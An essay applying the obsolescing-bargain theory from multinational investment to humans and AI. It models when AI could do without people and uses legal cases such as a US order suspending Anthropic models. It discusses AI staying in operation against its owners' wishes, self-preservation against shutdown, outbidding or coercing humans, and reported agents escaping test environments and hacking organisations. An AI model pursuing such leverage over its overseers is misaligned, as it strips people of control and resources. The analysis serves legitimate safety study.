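# Are humans the host state or the investor? The obsolescing bargain applied to humans and AI

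## How an obsolescing bargain works, and what makes a party the host or the investor

An obsolescing bargain is an agreement whose terms turn against an investor once the investment is in place, because power has shifted to the host state. The idea comes from the study of multinational companies. The investor is a foreign company that brings capital, technology or skill to a country and cannot easily take it back. The host state is the government with legal authority over the territory where the investment sits. At the start, the company can choose among countries, so it gets good terms. Ten years after it opens a mine, for example, local engineers know how to run it, and the government may ask for a bigger share or take over the whole mine.

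People's dealings with artificial intelligence (AI) could go a similar way. People pay for the chips and data centres that AI systems run on, supply the electricity and much of the skilled labour, and get useful work in return. If AI comes to need less of what people supply, the terms of that exchange may change. But it isn't obvious which party is the host and which is the investor. Humans resemble the investor if their contribution is the one that becomes redundant, and the host if what matters is that they control the land, the courts and the power switches. The two readings give opposite forecasts, because bargaining power shifts from the investor to the host over time.

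### Vernon's model

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated Harvard University's research project on multinational enterprises, introduced the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). According to Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), Vernon saw the company and the state as two legitimate institutions that do not fit together. Friction arises even when both gain from the deal, because the company answers to its shareholders and operates globally, while the state answers to its citizens and has power only within its borders.

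Eden, Lenway and Schuler restate the mechanism step by step in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*. It begins with a company that could invest elsewhere, or that knows how to mine copper when nobody in the country does. Either advantage means the government needs the company more than the company needs the government, so the government offers inducements to come. The terms also have to compensate the company for risk, since many prospects fail and the company bears the loss.

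Then the company builds the mine. It can't take an open pit home, so from then on the government can use the company's own assets as leverage. The company will put up with much worse treatment before it abandons those assets.

After that, the government tends to grow dissatisfied with the deal, especially when the project is far more profitable than anyone expected and large sums flow out to the parent firm. By 1998, Vernon had summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" Meanwhile, know-how spreads from the foreign company into the local economy, the economy develops, and local firms appear that could do the job. The government can now demand more, from higher taxes to outright expropriation, in which a party with the power to do so takes an owner's property, with or without compensation. Scholars usually cite the wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s, including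 that of Chile's copper mines.

One could read all this as a story about luck, in which the copper price jumps and the government wants its cut. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, argue that the trouble is there from the start, even if prices never move. In their model the company takes a fraction P of the total profit R out of the country, and the host keeps (1 − P)R. A higher P gives away a larger slice, but it also draws in more investment and so makes R bigger. The host does best where these two effects balance:

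(1 − P) × ∂R/∂P = R

The left side is the host's share of the extra profit that a slightly better offer brings in, and the right side is what the better offer costs the host. As the country develops, it needs the company's skills less, and the value of P that solves the equation falls. The terms the host agreed to in year one will therefore look too generous in year ten, even if the host negotiated in good faith.

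### A mine, in invented figures

Economists call this squeeze hold-up, which means demanding better terms from a partner after the partner has made a sunk investment, or spending it cannot recover by leaving. The party making the demand need not be a sovereign state. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) opens with a supplier who can adapt a piece of equipment to one customer's needs. The work costs $8,000 and raises the equipment's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, but is of no use to anyone else. Once the supplier has spent the money, the customer offers $1,000 for the work. The supplier accepts, because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A supplier who expects this does not do the work, and the net gain of $4,000 is lost.

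How much one party can extract from the other depends on what each would get if they reached no agreement. This is each party's fallback, and the two fallbacks together are called the disagreement point. A standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. When both value money in the same way, each party gets its fallback plus half of whatever the agreement adds.

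In an invented example, a mine costs 100 to build and yields 30 a year. The investor could earn 10 a year by putting its 100 elsewhere, so it will not build the mine for less than that. The host promises an even split of 15 each. The investor would then earn 5 a year more than it could elsewhere, and the host would get 15 a year from ground that had yielded nothing.

After the company builds the mine, the host asks to renegotiate. If the talks fail, the investor gets 0, and the host could run the mine alone at 40% of full output, which would bring it 12 out of a possible 30. An agreement adds 18, which the two sides split equally, so the investor gets 9 and the host gets 21. Some years later, the host could run the mine alone at 80%, which would bring it 24. An agreement then adds only 6, so the investor gets 3 and the host gets 27.

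The investor will keep running the mine for 3, because its alternative is now 0. But it would not have built the mine for less than the 10 it could earn elsewhere. An investor who foresees the renegotiation will therefore put its 100 elsewhere, and the host will get nothing. If the host could have committed to the original deal, it would have received 15 a year. Its power to reopen the deal makes it poorer if the investor foresees that power.

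Sinking its money weakens this investor's position, and so does the host's growing competence. If the host never learns to run the mine, both fallbacks are 0 after construction, the rule gives each side 15, and the host has nothing to gain by reopening the talks. Before the investor built, its fallback was the 10 it could earn elsewhere, so the same rule would have given it 20. By sinking its money, it lost the chance to hold out for more than 15. The host's growing competence then cuts the investor's income from 15 to 9 and later to 3. If h is the share of full output that the host could manage alone, the investor's income is 15 × (1 − h), which stays above the 10 it needs only while h is below one third.

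Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal attribute the investor's weaker position mainly to its investment being sunk. In their version, both sides start with a fallback of zero and agree on equal shares. Once the investment is sunk, the investor's share drops below half because a breakdown would hand that investment to the host. For a mine, it hardly matters whether the shift comes from the sunk investment or from the host's ability to replace the investor, since one follows closely on the other. The difference matters a good deal for AI, because the money may be spent long before AI can replace the people who spent it.

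In the laboratory, people often don't calculate whether an investment will pay off, or they trust their partner anyway. The paper on renegotiable options reports that human subjects in an experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) invested even under arrangements where, in theory, nobody should. An option contract that the parties could later renegotiate raised investment among these subjects, but when the paper tested AI agents in the same kind of game, their investment stayed at zero. The agents were playing against each other for profit, so the result does not directly apply to bargains between agents and people. It does suggest that some hold-up problems that trust eases among humans would return in full between parties that calculate their returns.

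### What would make the host's promise hold

A promise is credible if the promiser will still have reason to keep it when the time comes, or if somebody can then force the promiser to keep it. The host's promise of 15 each meets neither condition.

Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* covers the first route, the host's own reasons to keep the deal. A host gains now by expropriating but also wants later investment, and this tension shapes the contracts the two sides sign. In the invented mine example, reopening the deal earns the host an extra 6 a year at first (21 instead of 15) and an extra 12 later. But if that would scare off another investor who is considering a similar mine on the same terms, the host would lose 15 a year, so it does better to keep its word. This holds only while further mines remain possible. If everybody knows which mine will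 be the last, its investor has no such protection, and the investor before that one can work this out.

The other way to hold a host to its promises is outside enforcement, which is difficult against a sovereign state. In 1997 Mongolia passed a mining law that allowed for "stability agreements", which guaranteed that a company's negotiated terms would not change for a set period, typically 20 to 60 years according to Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal. In 2006, with metal prices booming, Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax. A contract can specify that the law of New York or London governs it, but no court there can impose a serious penalty on a foreign government that breaks it. Bilateral investment treaties spread for this reason. They are agreements between two governments that usually send disputes to international arbitration. Guzmán, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, describes them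 as a way for developing countries to make binding commitments to investors, but adds that these countries may be worse off as a group because they compete for the same investment. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal judge the treaties more successful than stability clauses, though expropriations have continued.

Eden and colleagues report that entry bargains seldom obsolesced in practice, contrary to the model's prediction. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, similarly found clear obsolescence in mining and oil but not in manufacturing. In Mexico's car industry, companies' bargaining position even strengthened after entry. Eden and colleagues therefore recast the model as continuing political bargaining, in which companies and governments, each with its own goals, resources and constraints, negotiate repeatedly over many policies.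 They treat the obsolescing bargain as a rare special case.

### Five features that a mine keeps together

If obsolescence is only one possible outcome, it helps to know which facts about the two parties produce it. In mining, the investor sinks its money first and, until it does, is free to go elsewhere. The host country has authority over the site, learns to run it, and cannot convincingly promise to leave the terms alone. Because these features nearly always occur together, scholars of mining have had little need to ask which of them makes a party the host. That question does need an answer for humans and AI, and nobody seems to have completed the comparison feature by feature.

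In terms of sunk assets, humans look like the investor. People paid for the data centres, and much of the equipment in them would be worth far less if nobody wanted to run AI on it. The text and code used in training are a more unusual contribution, because the people who wrote them still have them but cannot withdraw them from a model already trained on them. It is harder to say what AI has sunk, because an AI system exists as a result of human spending and had no capital of its own to place elsewhere.

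Authority, by contrast, suggests that humans are the host. *Sovereignty@Bay* (Kobrin, 2009) ties the authority of the modern state to exclusive control of a territory with clear borders, where the state makes the rules and has a monopoly of force. Expropriating a mine takes both, because a decree works only if the police can enforce it at the site. At present people have both legal authority over AI and physical control of it, since they own the machines and can cut the power. But the same chapter describes a weakness in this kind of authority, which is that no single state can see or control the whole of a company that operates in many states. This weakness also applies to AI, because copies of a model can run in several countries at once, even though each data centre stays in one place.

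In the mine, the largest effect came from the host learning to do without the investor, which took the investor from 15 to 3. The matching quantity for AI is its independence, θ, the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human contributions. θ ranges from 0, where AI stops when people stop, to 1, where AI is self-sufficient, meaning that AI and machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. People who hand over more and more tasks may also forget how to do them, so humans could become more dependent while AI becomes less so. Mining has no real counterpart to this, because the foreign company's engineers do not forget how to mine while they teach the locals.

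A country cannot move, but a mining company can go anywhere until it has built a mine. Humans are roughly as fixed in place as a country. They can still decline to go on, by not building the next data centre or by switching off the ones they have, but they would lose whatever AI was doing for them. AI systems are software, so in that sense they are very mobile, but wherever they go they need chips and electricity that somebody owns.

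Existing work about AI comes closest to Vernon's problem when it deals with credibility. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models cooperation between humans and AI as a bargain with disagreement payoffs. An AI that will later be able to manage without humans has trouble making its present cooperation count as a promise to keep cooperating. In the model, humans respond by halting the AI in the cases where its later independence and bargaining power would be greatest, much as an investor who foresees a worse deal later decides not to invest. A device that bound the AI to its promise would solve the problem, but it would have to keep working even if the AI became able to outthink whoever enforces it. People would also have to negotiate the device's terms with the power they had at the time. In the paper's account, such devices are therefore likely to work best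 while humans still have leverage, meaning something they can withhold or a penalty they can impose if bargaining fails. Humans can have a credibility problem too, because people who can switch a system off at any moment cannot easily make a believable promise never to do so.

| Feature | In a mine | To test for humans | To test for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinks assets first | Investor | Can people recover what they have put into AI? | Does AI put in anything that it could lose? |
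| Has legal and physical authority | Host | Will ownership and the off-switch go on working? | Could AI gain control of the sites it runs on? |
| Learns to do without the other | Host | Are people keeping the skills to manage without AI? | How high can θ go, and how fast? |
| Can leave | Investor, until it builds | Can people stop building or using AI at a price they would pay? | Can AI move to chips and power that other people control? |
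| Makes a promise that is not credible | Host | Would people keep promises to a system they could shut down? | Would AI keep promises to people it no longer needed? |

If humans are the investor on the first row and the host on the second, they combine the roles in a way that neither party does in Vernon's model. The mine example shows how much this can matter. If the party able to run the mine at 80% does not control the site, and the other side can lock the gates when talks fail, the skilled party's fallback is 0 instead of 24. The split then goes back to 15 each, so the skilled party gets 15 a year instead of 27, even though its skill has not changed.

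If AI takes that party's place and people are the ones who built the site, θ = 0.8 adds nothing to AI's bargaining power so long as people can switch AI off and would do it. If AI has an even chance of staying in operation against its owners' wishes, its expected fallback rises to 12, and the human share falls from 15 to 9. If it is certain to stay in operation, people get 3, as the mining company did. AI's skill is the same in all three cases. The human share depends on whether the people who built the site can still close it and whether they would, since they would lose their own 15 by closing it.

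Under today's law, an AI system seems to be neither host nor investor but the asset, like the mine in a mining deal. The law treats it as somebody's property, and an owner who builds on his own land has no host who could change the terms. That description is no longer enough once AI systems can do a growing part of the work without the people who paid for them, and either pursue aims of their own or act for someone whose interests differ from those of the people who paid. There are then two parties with something to divide, and the human share depends on what people can still withhold.

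## Humans as the investor whose contribution becomes redundant

The case for seeing humans as the investor starts with how much they have put into AI, which is far more than they can now withhold from it. They supply data, training, money, chips and labour, and they can't take much of it back. As AI learns to do what they did, it (or whoever runs it) gains less from human cooperation and will offer less in return.

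The argument depends most on the claim that AI learns to do without people. In the mine example, an investor that had sunk everything still kept 15 a year as long as the host could not run the mine alone. If AI always needed people, being unable to get their data back would hardly matter to them.

### Which contributions people can still withhold

Humans have already supplied the text used to train AI, the money spent on data centres, and hours of rating models' answers for use in training. These contributions are sunk, because AI keeps the benefit whether or not the two sides reach an agreement. They therefore add nothing to what an agreement is worth, and people can't bargain with them again.

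Humans have to keep renewing other contributions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what AI would have to do for itself if every human died. Just to keep running, AI systems would need to maintain, repair and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings. To grow, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. People do or oversee most of this work today and could stop.

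Chips are partly sunk and partly renewed, because whoever has a chip can use it for years, but it eventually wears out and somebody has to make another. The strength of a threat to stop work therefore depends on how long people could keep up the stoppage. A week without new chips would barely affect AI companies, but a week without workers at the power stations could shut down those companies and everyone else.

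Skill can also change from a renewed contribution into a sunk one. As long as only a technician knows how to handle an unreliable machine, the employer needs the technician to keep coming to work. Once a model has learned the same thing, that knowledge is as sunk as the text of an old novel. The foreign engineers in Vernon's account similarly weakened their company's position by teaching the locals.

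Yamakawa (2024) suggests in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* that people might deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their leverage, since human help could greatly speed up the process. He adds that if AI systems are meant to preserve themselves, such a delay could entrench a conflict with them.

### How independent AI can become before humans lose out

Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* turns the argument into a checkable condition. In his model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources and AI gets the remaining 1 − x. "AI" means all AI systems together, treated as one party that behaves as if it had a goal. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it.

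AI's output depends on its capability κ, which is what it produces from one unit of resources at full productivity. It reaches full productivity only if humans get at least x̄, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure working. Below x̄, its productivity drops to the fraction θ. So AI produces

κ(1 − x) if x is at least x̄, and κθ(1 − x) if it is not.

Mohseni writes the human payoff as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. AI raises s, so humans can now get the same payoff with a smaller share, x_h = 1/s. If s is 5, they need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before.

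Now suppose that AI has no care for humans, meaning that it gives them resources only to pay for what they provide. Without them it would have everything and produce κθ. Under an agreement it produces κ(1 − x), which is more only if x is below 1 − θ. Offering humans less than x̄ makes no sense for AI, because it would be giving up resources without getting the help. And humans come out ahead only if x is above x_h. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

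θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With s = 5 and x̄ = 0.05, the larger of the two shares is 0.2, and the limit is θ = 0.8.

| Independence θ | Largest share AI would give up | Human payoff from that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The condition does not depend on the AI's capability. An AI that is a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times more both with and without human help, so the fraction it would give up for that help stays the same. In this model, humans could do better with an extremely capable AI that still needed them at the power stations than with a much weaker one that did not.

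The limit also changes with s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, x_h falls to 0.1 and the limit rises to 0.9. This partly answers people who expect AI to make the world so rich that keeping humans will take almost no resources. It may well take very few, but that gives an AI without care no reason to keep them. At θ = 1, such an AI loses something on every unit it leaves to humans, however few units they need.

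The limit is generous because it only shows whether a mutually beneficial share exists, and the parties may settle on a worse one. Mohseni uses a version of the Nash rule with a weight for AI's bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. As that weight approaches its maximum, humans get only enough to make them accept the deal and keep working. Suppose a breakdown would cost them half of what they had before AI, leaving them at 0.32. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power could then offer a deal that also leaves them at about 0.32, which takes less than 8% of the resources. It could do this even at θ = 0, where the AI would produce nothing without humans.

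Mohseni traces one path on which AI's independence, its bargaining power and the human cost of a breakdown rise together. On this path, s is 3, so the limit on θ is two thirds, but humans fall below their old position when θ is only about one third. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, the condition on θ held in 62% of cases, but exchange alone kept humans above their old position in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't forecasts. But they show how much of the danger comes from AI's bargaining power, which the model assumes grows with its capability.

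### What an hour of human work would be worth

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which Mohseni cites, finds that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. If two dollars' worth of computing can do an hour of your job, an employer who cares only about the result will pay you at most two dollars for that hour.

The best-known reply is comparative advantage: you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Noah Smith, an economics writer, uses this idea to argue that most people may still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Suppose an hour of computing can either earn $1,000 in chip design or do five hours of a bookkeeper's work. A bookkeeper who works for an hour then frees twelve minutes of computing, which can earn $200 in chip design. The AI's operator gains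 by paying the bookkeeper anything less than $200 an hour, even though the AI is five times as fast at bookkeeping.

This is compatible with Restrepo's result, since $200 is what the replacement computing costs when computing is scarce. If computing were so abundant that one more hour brought in only $10, the same bookkeeper would be worth $2 an hour. Smith names an exception that could make things worse if people can turn energy into computing. Starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable, since the energy used to feed the bookkeeper could run chips.

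Mohseni replies that comparative advantage, even when it holds, doesn't guarantee that humans will be as well off as before. It means that humans add something to what AI can produce, so θ is below 1. But to be as well off, they must add more than the share they need, so 1 − θ has to exceed x_h. With s = 5 and θ = 0.9, people would still have useful work, but their payoff would be at most 0.39 instead of 0.63. They could get 0.39 only if AI couldn't buy the same help more cheaply from other people.

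Smith's argument looks strong for now, while AI companies want more chips than anyone can make. Its weakness is that these companies are spending heavily to end that scarcity.

### How much of the work AI already does

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tracks how quickly AI is learning to do paid work. It uses 240 projects that human professionals had completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

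By July 2026 the best score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of that name, about twice that of its closest rivals. Some of the rise up to July came from better tools and larger budgets. The first agents could spend $30 per project, while the July leader could spend $150, which is still less than the median professional's fee.

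Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* provides much less evidence about θ, because it excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and work that takes a long time to evaluate. An AI could score 100% and still lose power a few days after human engineers stopped running the power station.

θ can be low even when AI does most tasks, because it is not an average over tasks. Suppose AI did 99% of the tasks in making chips, and people did the 1% without which no chip gets finished. If people stopped, production would stop, and θ would be close to 0 once the existing chips wore out. So AI's independence may not rise steadily with the index. It could stay low through years of rapid automation, then rise abruptly when the last indispensable human tasks are automated.

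Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand fell by about 7% in the job categories most exposed to language models. In those categories, a freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became about 7.8% less predictive of who got hired, while the hourly rate became more predictive. These changes are small, but they are what one would expect if clients had begun to care less about who does the work. The data end before most of the rise in the Remote Labor Index.

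However, new kinds of work for people may keep appearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. Mohseni accepts that a continuous supply of new human tasks could keep AI dependent on people indefinitely. But AI could learn each new task too, so people stay ahead only if new tasks appear faster than AI masters them. The rise in AI's score on a benchmark of paid work, from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months, makes that look less likely.

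### When AI could maintain itself

Cotra wrote at the start of 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. He sees a less than 10% chance of it within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens, and his median estimate is 50 years. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they disagreed much more about AI's physical abilities than about its cognitive ones.

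Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are of little use mainly because the software that controls them isn't good enough. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, so there would be plenty for better software to control. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. He concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do a great deal if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

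Events since then favour Cotra on the software. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version. But simulated joints don't wear out, and Lee's better argument is about wear. A human body can work for decades in many different places. Even with excellent software, a robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory every week because of a worn motor.

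Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch. Six years before the debate, he saw them working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots aren't everywhere, and he can't say exactly why. He suspects they needed more engineering and human upkeep than the thin profits on a delivered lunch would pay for.

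Cotra asks whether one should just extrapolate once production of good robots is doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably with scale, but he thinks repairability does not improve predictably with scale. They also differ on how many robots are needed. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee has 100 million to a billion in mind. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double output annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years, assuming that none break. That would be enough for Cotra's estimate, but reaching Lee's range would take 14 to 17 years, even if today's robots were already good enough.

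People also have tacit knowledge, which they haven't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings keep one particular machine from failing.

Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply, so it would be profitable to train AI to do the jobs of TSMC's workers. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure how profitable this would be, because he expects that the factories have already automated most of their routine work and that the remaining workers are there to fix what breaks.

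Cotra seems to have the stronger argument about chip factories, because the shortage gives companies a strong reason to try to automate them. Her case is weaker for the thousands of products further up the supply chain, where the reward for automating any one job is small. Lee points to people who climb telephone poles or work in crawl spaces, and to a mine in Chile that needs somebody on site. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over this work all at once, much as language models took over many kinds of writing. If she is right, θ would rise late and fast.

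She also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems design tiny self-replicating machines that are partly biological. Lee thinks that could take decades to develop. There is little independent evidence to decide between their views. Yamakawa listed 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself and concluded that full self-sufficiency could take more than a century. However, he got his difficulty ratings by asking language models, so they are weak evidence about timing.

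An earlier milestone may matter more for the bargain between humans and AI. Cotra and Lee both think AI will be able to run an economy using human bodies well before it can run one without them. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. Lee puts this a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost. AI would then still need people, but not their expertise, and almost anyone could replace anyone else.

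Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track that number as it shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group that AI had coerced or won over would be enough to sustain it. The rest of humanity would then have no leverage from withholding its contribution, even though AI would not yet be self-sufficient.

### What people could keep supplying

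Foreign investors have sometimes escaped redundancy. Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries, using the parent company's ownership share to measure the outcome of bargaining. Power could shift to the host where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely integrated into a global business. Where technology kept changing, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the company's position could even improve. Eden and colleagues explain that a company can keep a country dependent by continually supplying new technology and products, as long as its knowledge is hard to copy.

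Investors can even regain lost power. Kobrin notes that oil companies regained some when production moved to deep and difficult offshore fields, because host countries needed their expertise again. So θ might fall as well as rise. If AI moved into work where its training was of little use, people who knew the work would be more valuable to it, at least for a while.

To follow the manufacturers' example, though, people would have to keep bringing AI something new before it had finished learning the last thing. Research and design would once have been obvious candidates. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its models have solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Of the two parties, AI now looks more like Kobrin's manufacturer, which brings in new technology faster than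 the other side can copy it.

Humans have been harder to replace as judges of whether work is good. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on the Remote Labor Index passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.25%. The automated judge missed faults that a person would find by opening the files in the right program. AI may well close this gap in computer skills. People will remain the authority on what they want, but an AI that doesn't care about them needs to know this only while it has something to gain from pleasing them.

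Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects humans to have a lasting advantage over AI because people care about other people. For example, a patient may prefer a human nurse to a better machine. This preference could keep many people in work. But the patient pays for the care, so the money moves from one human to another. This doesn't raise the price that AI, or whoever runs it, would pay for human cooperation.

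That leaves the physical jobs on Lee's list, which are probably the best candidates for the next decade or two. They would give people as a whole a strong position, since AI could not go on for long without them, but they would do little for any one worker who could be replaced by another person with an earpiece. Unlike a manufacturer's new products, these jobs are old tasks that AI hasn't learned yet, so the leverage they provide shrinks with each one it learns.

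### An investor can go home

The comparison fails once the investor has lost, because humans have less to fall back on than a company does. A mining company that abandons a mine still has its other mines, its headquarters and shareholders who live in another country. In the mine example its fallback was 0, so it lost only the 100 it had sunk. People live where the investment is and have no second economy to go back to.

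In Mohseni's model, if humans could return to life as it was before AI, their fallback would be 0.63, and no amount of AI bargaining power could push them below it. They would lose only what AI had added. They can end up worse off than before AI because, if bargaining breaks down, they may also lose things they already had. An AI could cause such losses without a war by outbidding people for land, energy and materials.

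Matthew Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people would keep their old standard of living if AI could get what it wanted without taking anything from them. But he doubts that an AI with open-ended goals would leave their resources alone, because almost any such goal can use more of them. One of his examples is the horses and mules of the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The comparison is limited because humans, unlike horses, own property and make laws.

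## Humans as the host state with territory and legal authority

Humans look like the host state because they own the land under the data centres, the power stations that supply them and the chips inside, and they write the laws that apply there. They can also stop a system by cutting its power. This is easier in one respect than what Vernon's host faced. A government gains little by seizing a mine until it has people who can run it, but humans can switch off an AI without being able to do its work.

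On this reading, humans enter the period of advanced AI with most of the leverage. They hold the computing power and the money, including the money that buys what AI produces, and they can do physical work that early AI systems will do badly. AI has no territory to retreat to, and it could grow much faster by renting people's existing power stations and factories than by building its own, as long as the terms were bearable.

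Vernon's foreign company could also own property, go to court and make powerful allies, which are protections that AI lacks. Eden and colleagues describe two American copper companies that Chile nationalised. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had built none inside the country and got nothing.

### What the law lets an AI system do

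Under current law, an AI system could not have owned the mine. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe today's systems as the property of the companies that create them, with no legal rights or duties. If you promised an AI computing time in return for work, no court would enforce the deal against either of you. Corporations can make contracts, hold property and sue, so being non-human isn't the obstacle.

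Some American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and adds Tennessee to those that have passed one. James (2026) reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, that Kentucky may follow.

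The Ohio bill would matter most for a bargain between humans and AI. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the bill as introduced would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a leadership position in a business. An AI system would then have to act through a person or company that can do these things, and courts know how to deal with people and companies. The sponsors of these bills mostly have other concerns, such as religious belief and making sure that a human answers for any harm.

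Denying AI systems all rights also has a drawback for the host, because it makes them harder to deter. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company will want to switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects this has little more to lose, so the threat of further punishment does little to deter it. Vernon's host could raise a tax by two points or ask for a slightly larger share, and the foreign company would pay because it still had something to protect. Humans can retrain an AI or turn it off, but they have few milder penalties they can apply to it directly. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to contract, own property and sue, partly so that they would have something to lose.

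### The authority in use

Governments can use the whole range of penalties against AI companies, and in June 2026 the United States used a severe one. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models for everyone.

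The government was worried about a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them too. It complied with the directive but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds.

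The legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He thinks the government probably used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation a new rule would need. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. But it is far from clear that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet is receiving an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

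Anthropic took its models offline within hours, without waiting for a court to settle the matter. The government's behaviour, then and afterward, fits Vernon's account of a strong host. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

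By then the host had reopened the deal after entry and obtained better terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Some of these changes built on earlier cooperation, so not all of them resulted from the order.

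The European Union has similar legal powers and has used them more gently. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, examine a model and fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that the powers cover any provider that offers such a model in the EU, so a company can't escape them by having its headquarters elsewhere.

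The Commission prefers to start with talks. By December 6, it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information about incidents in which their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research.

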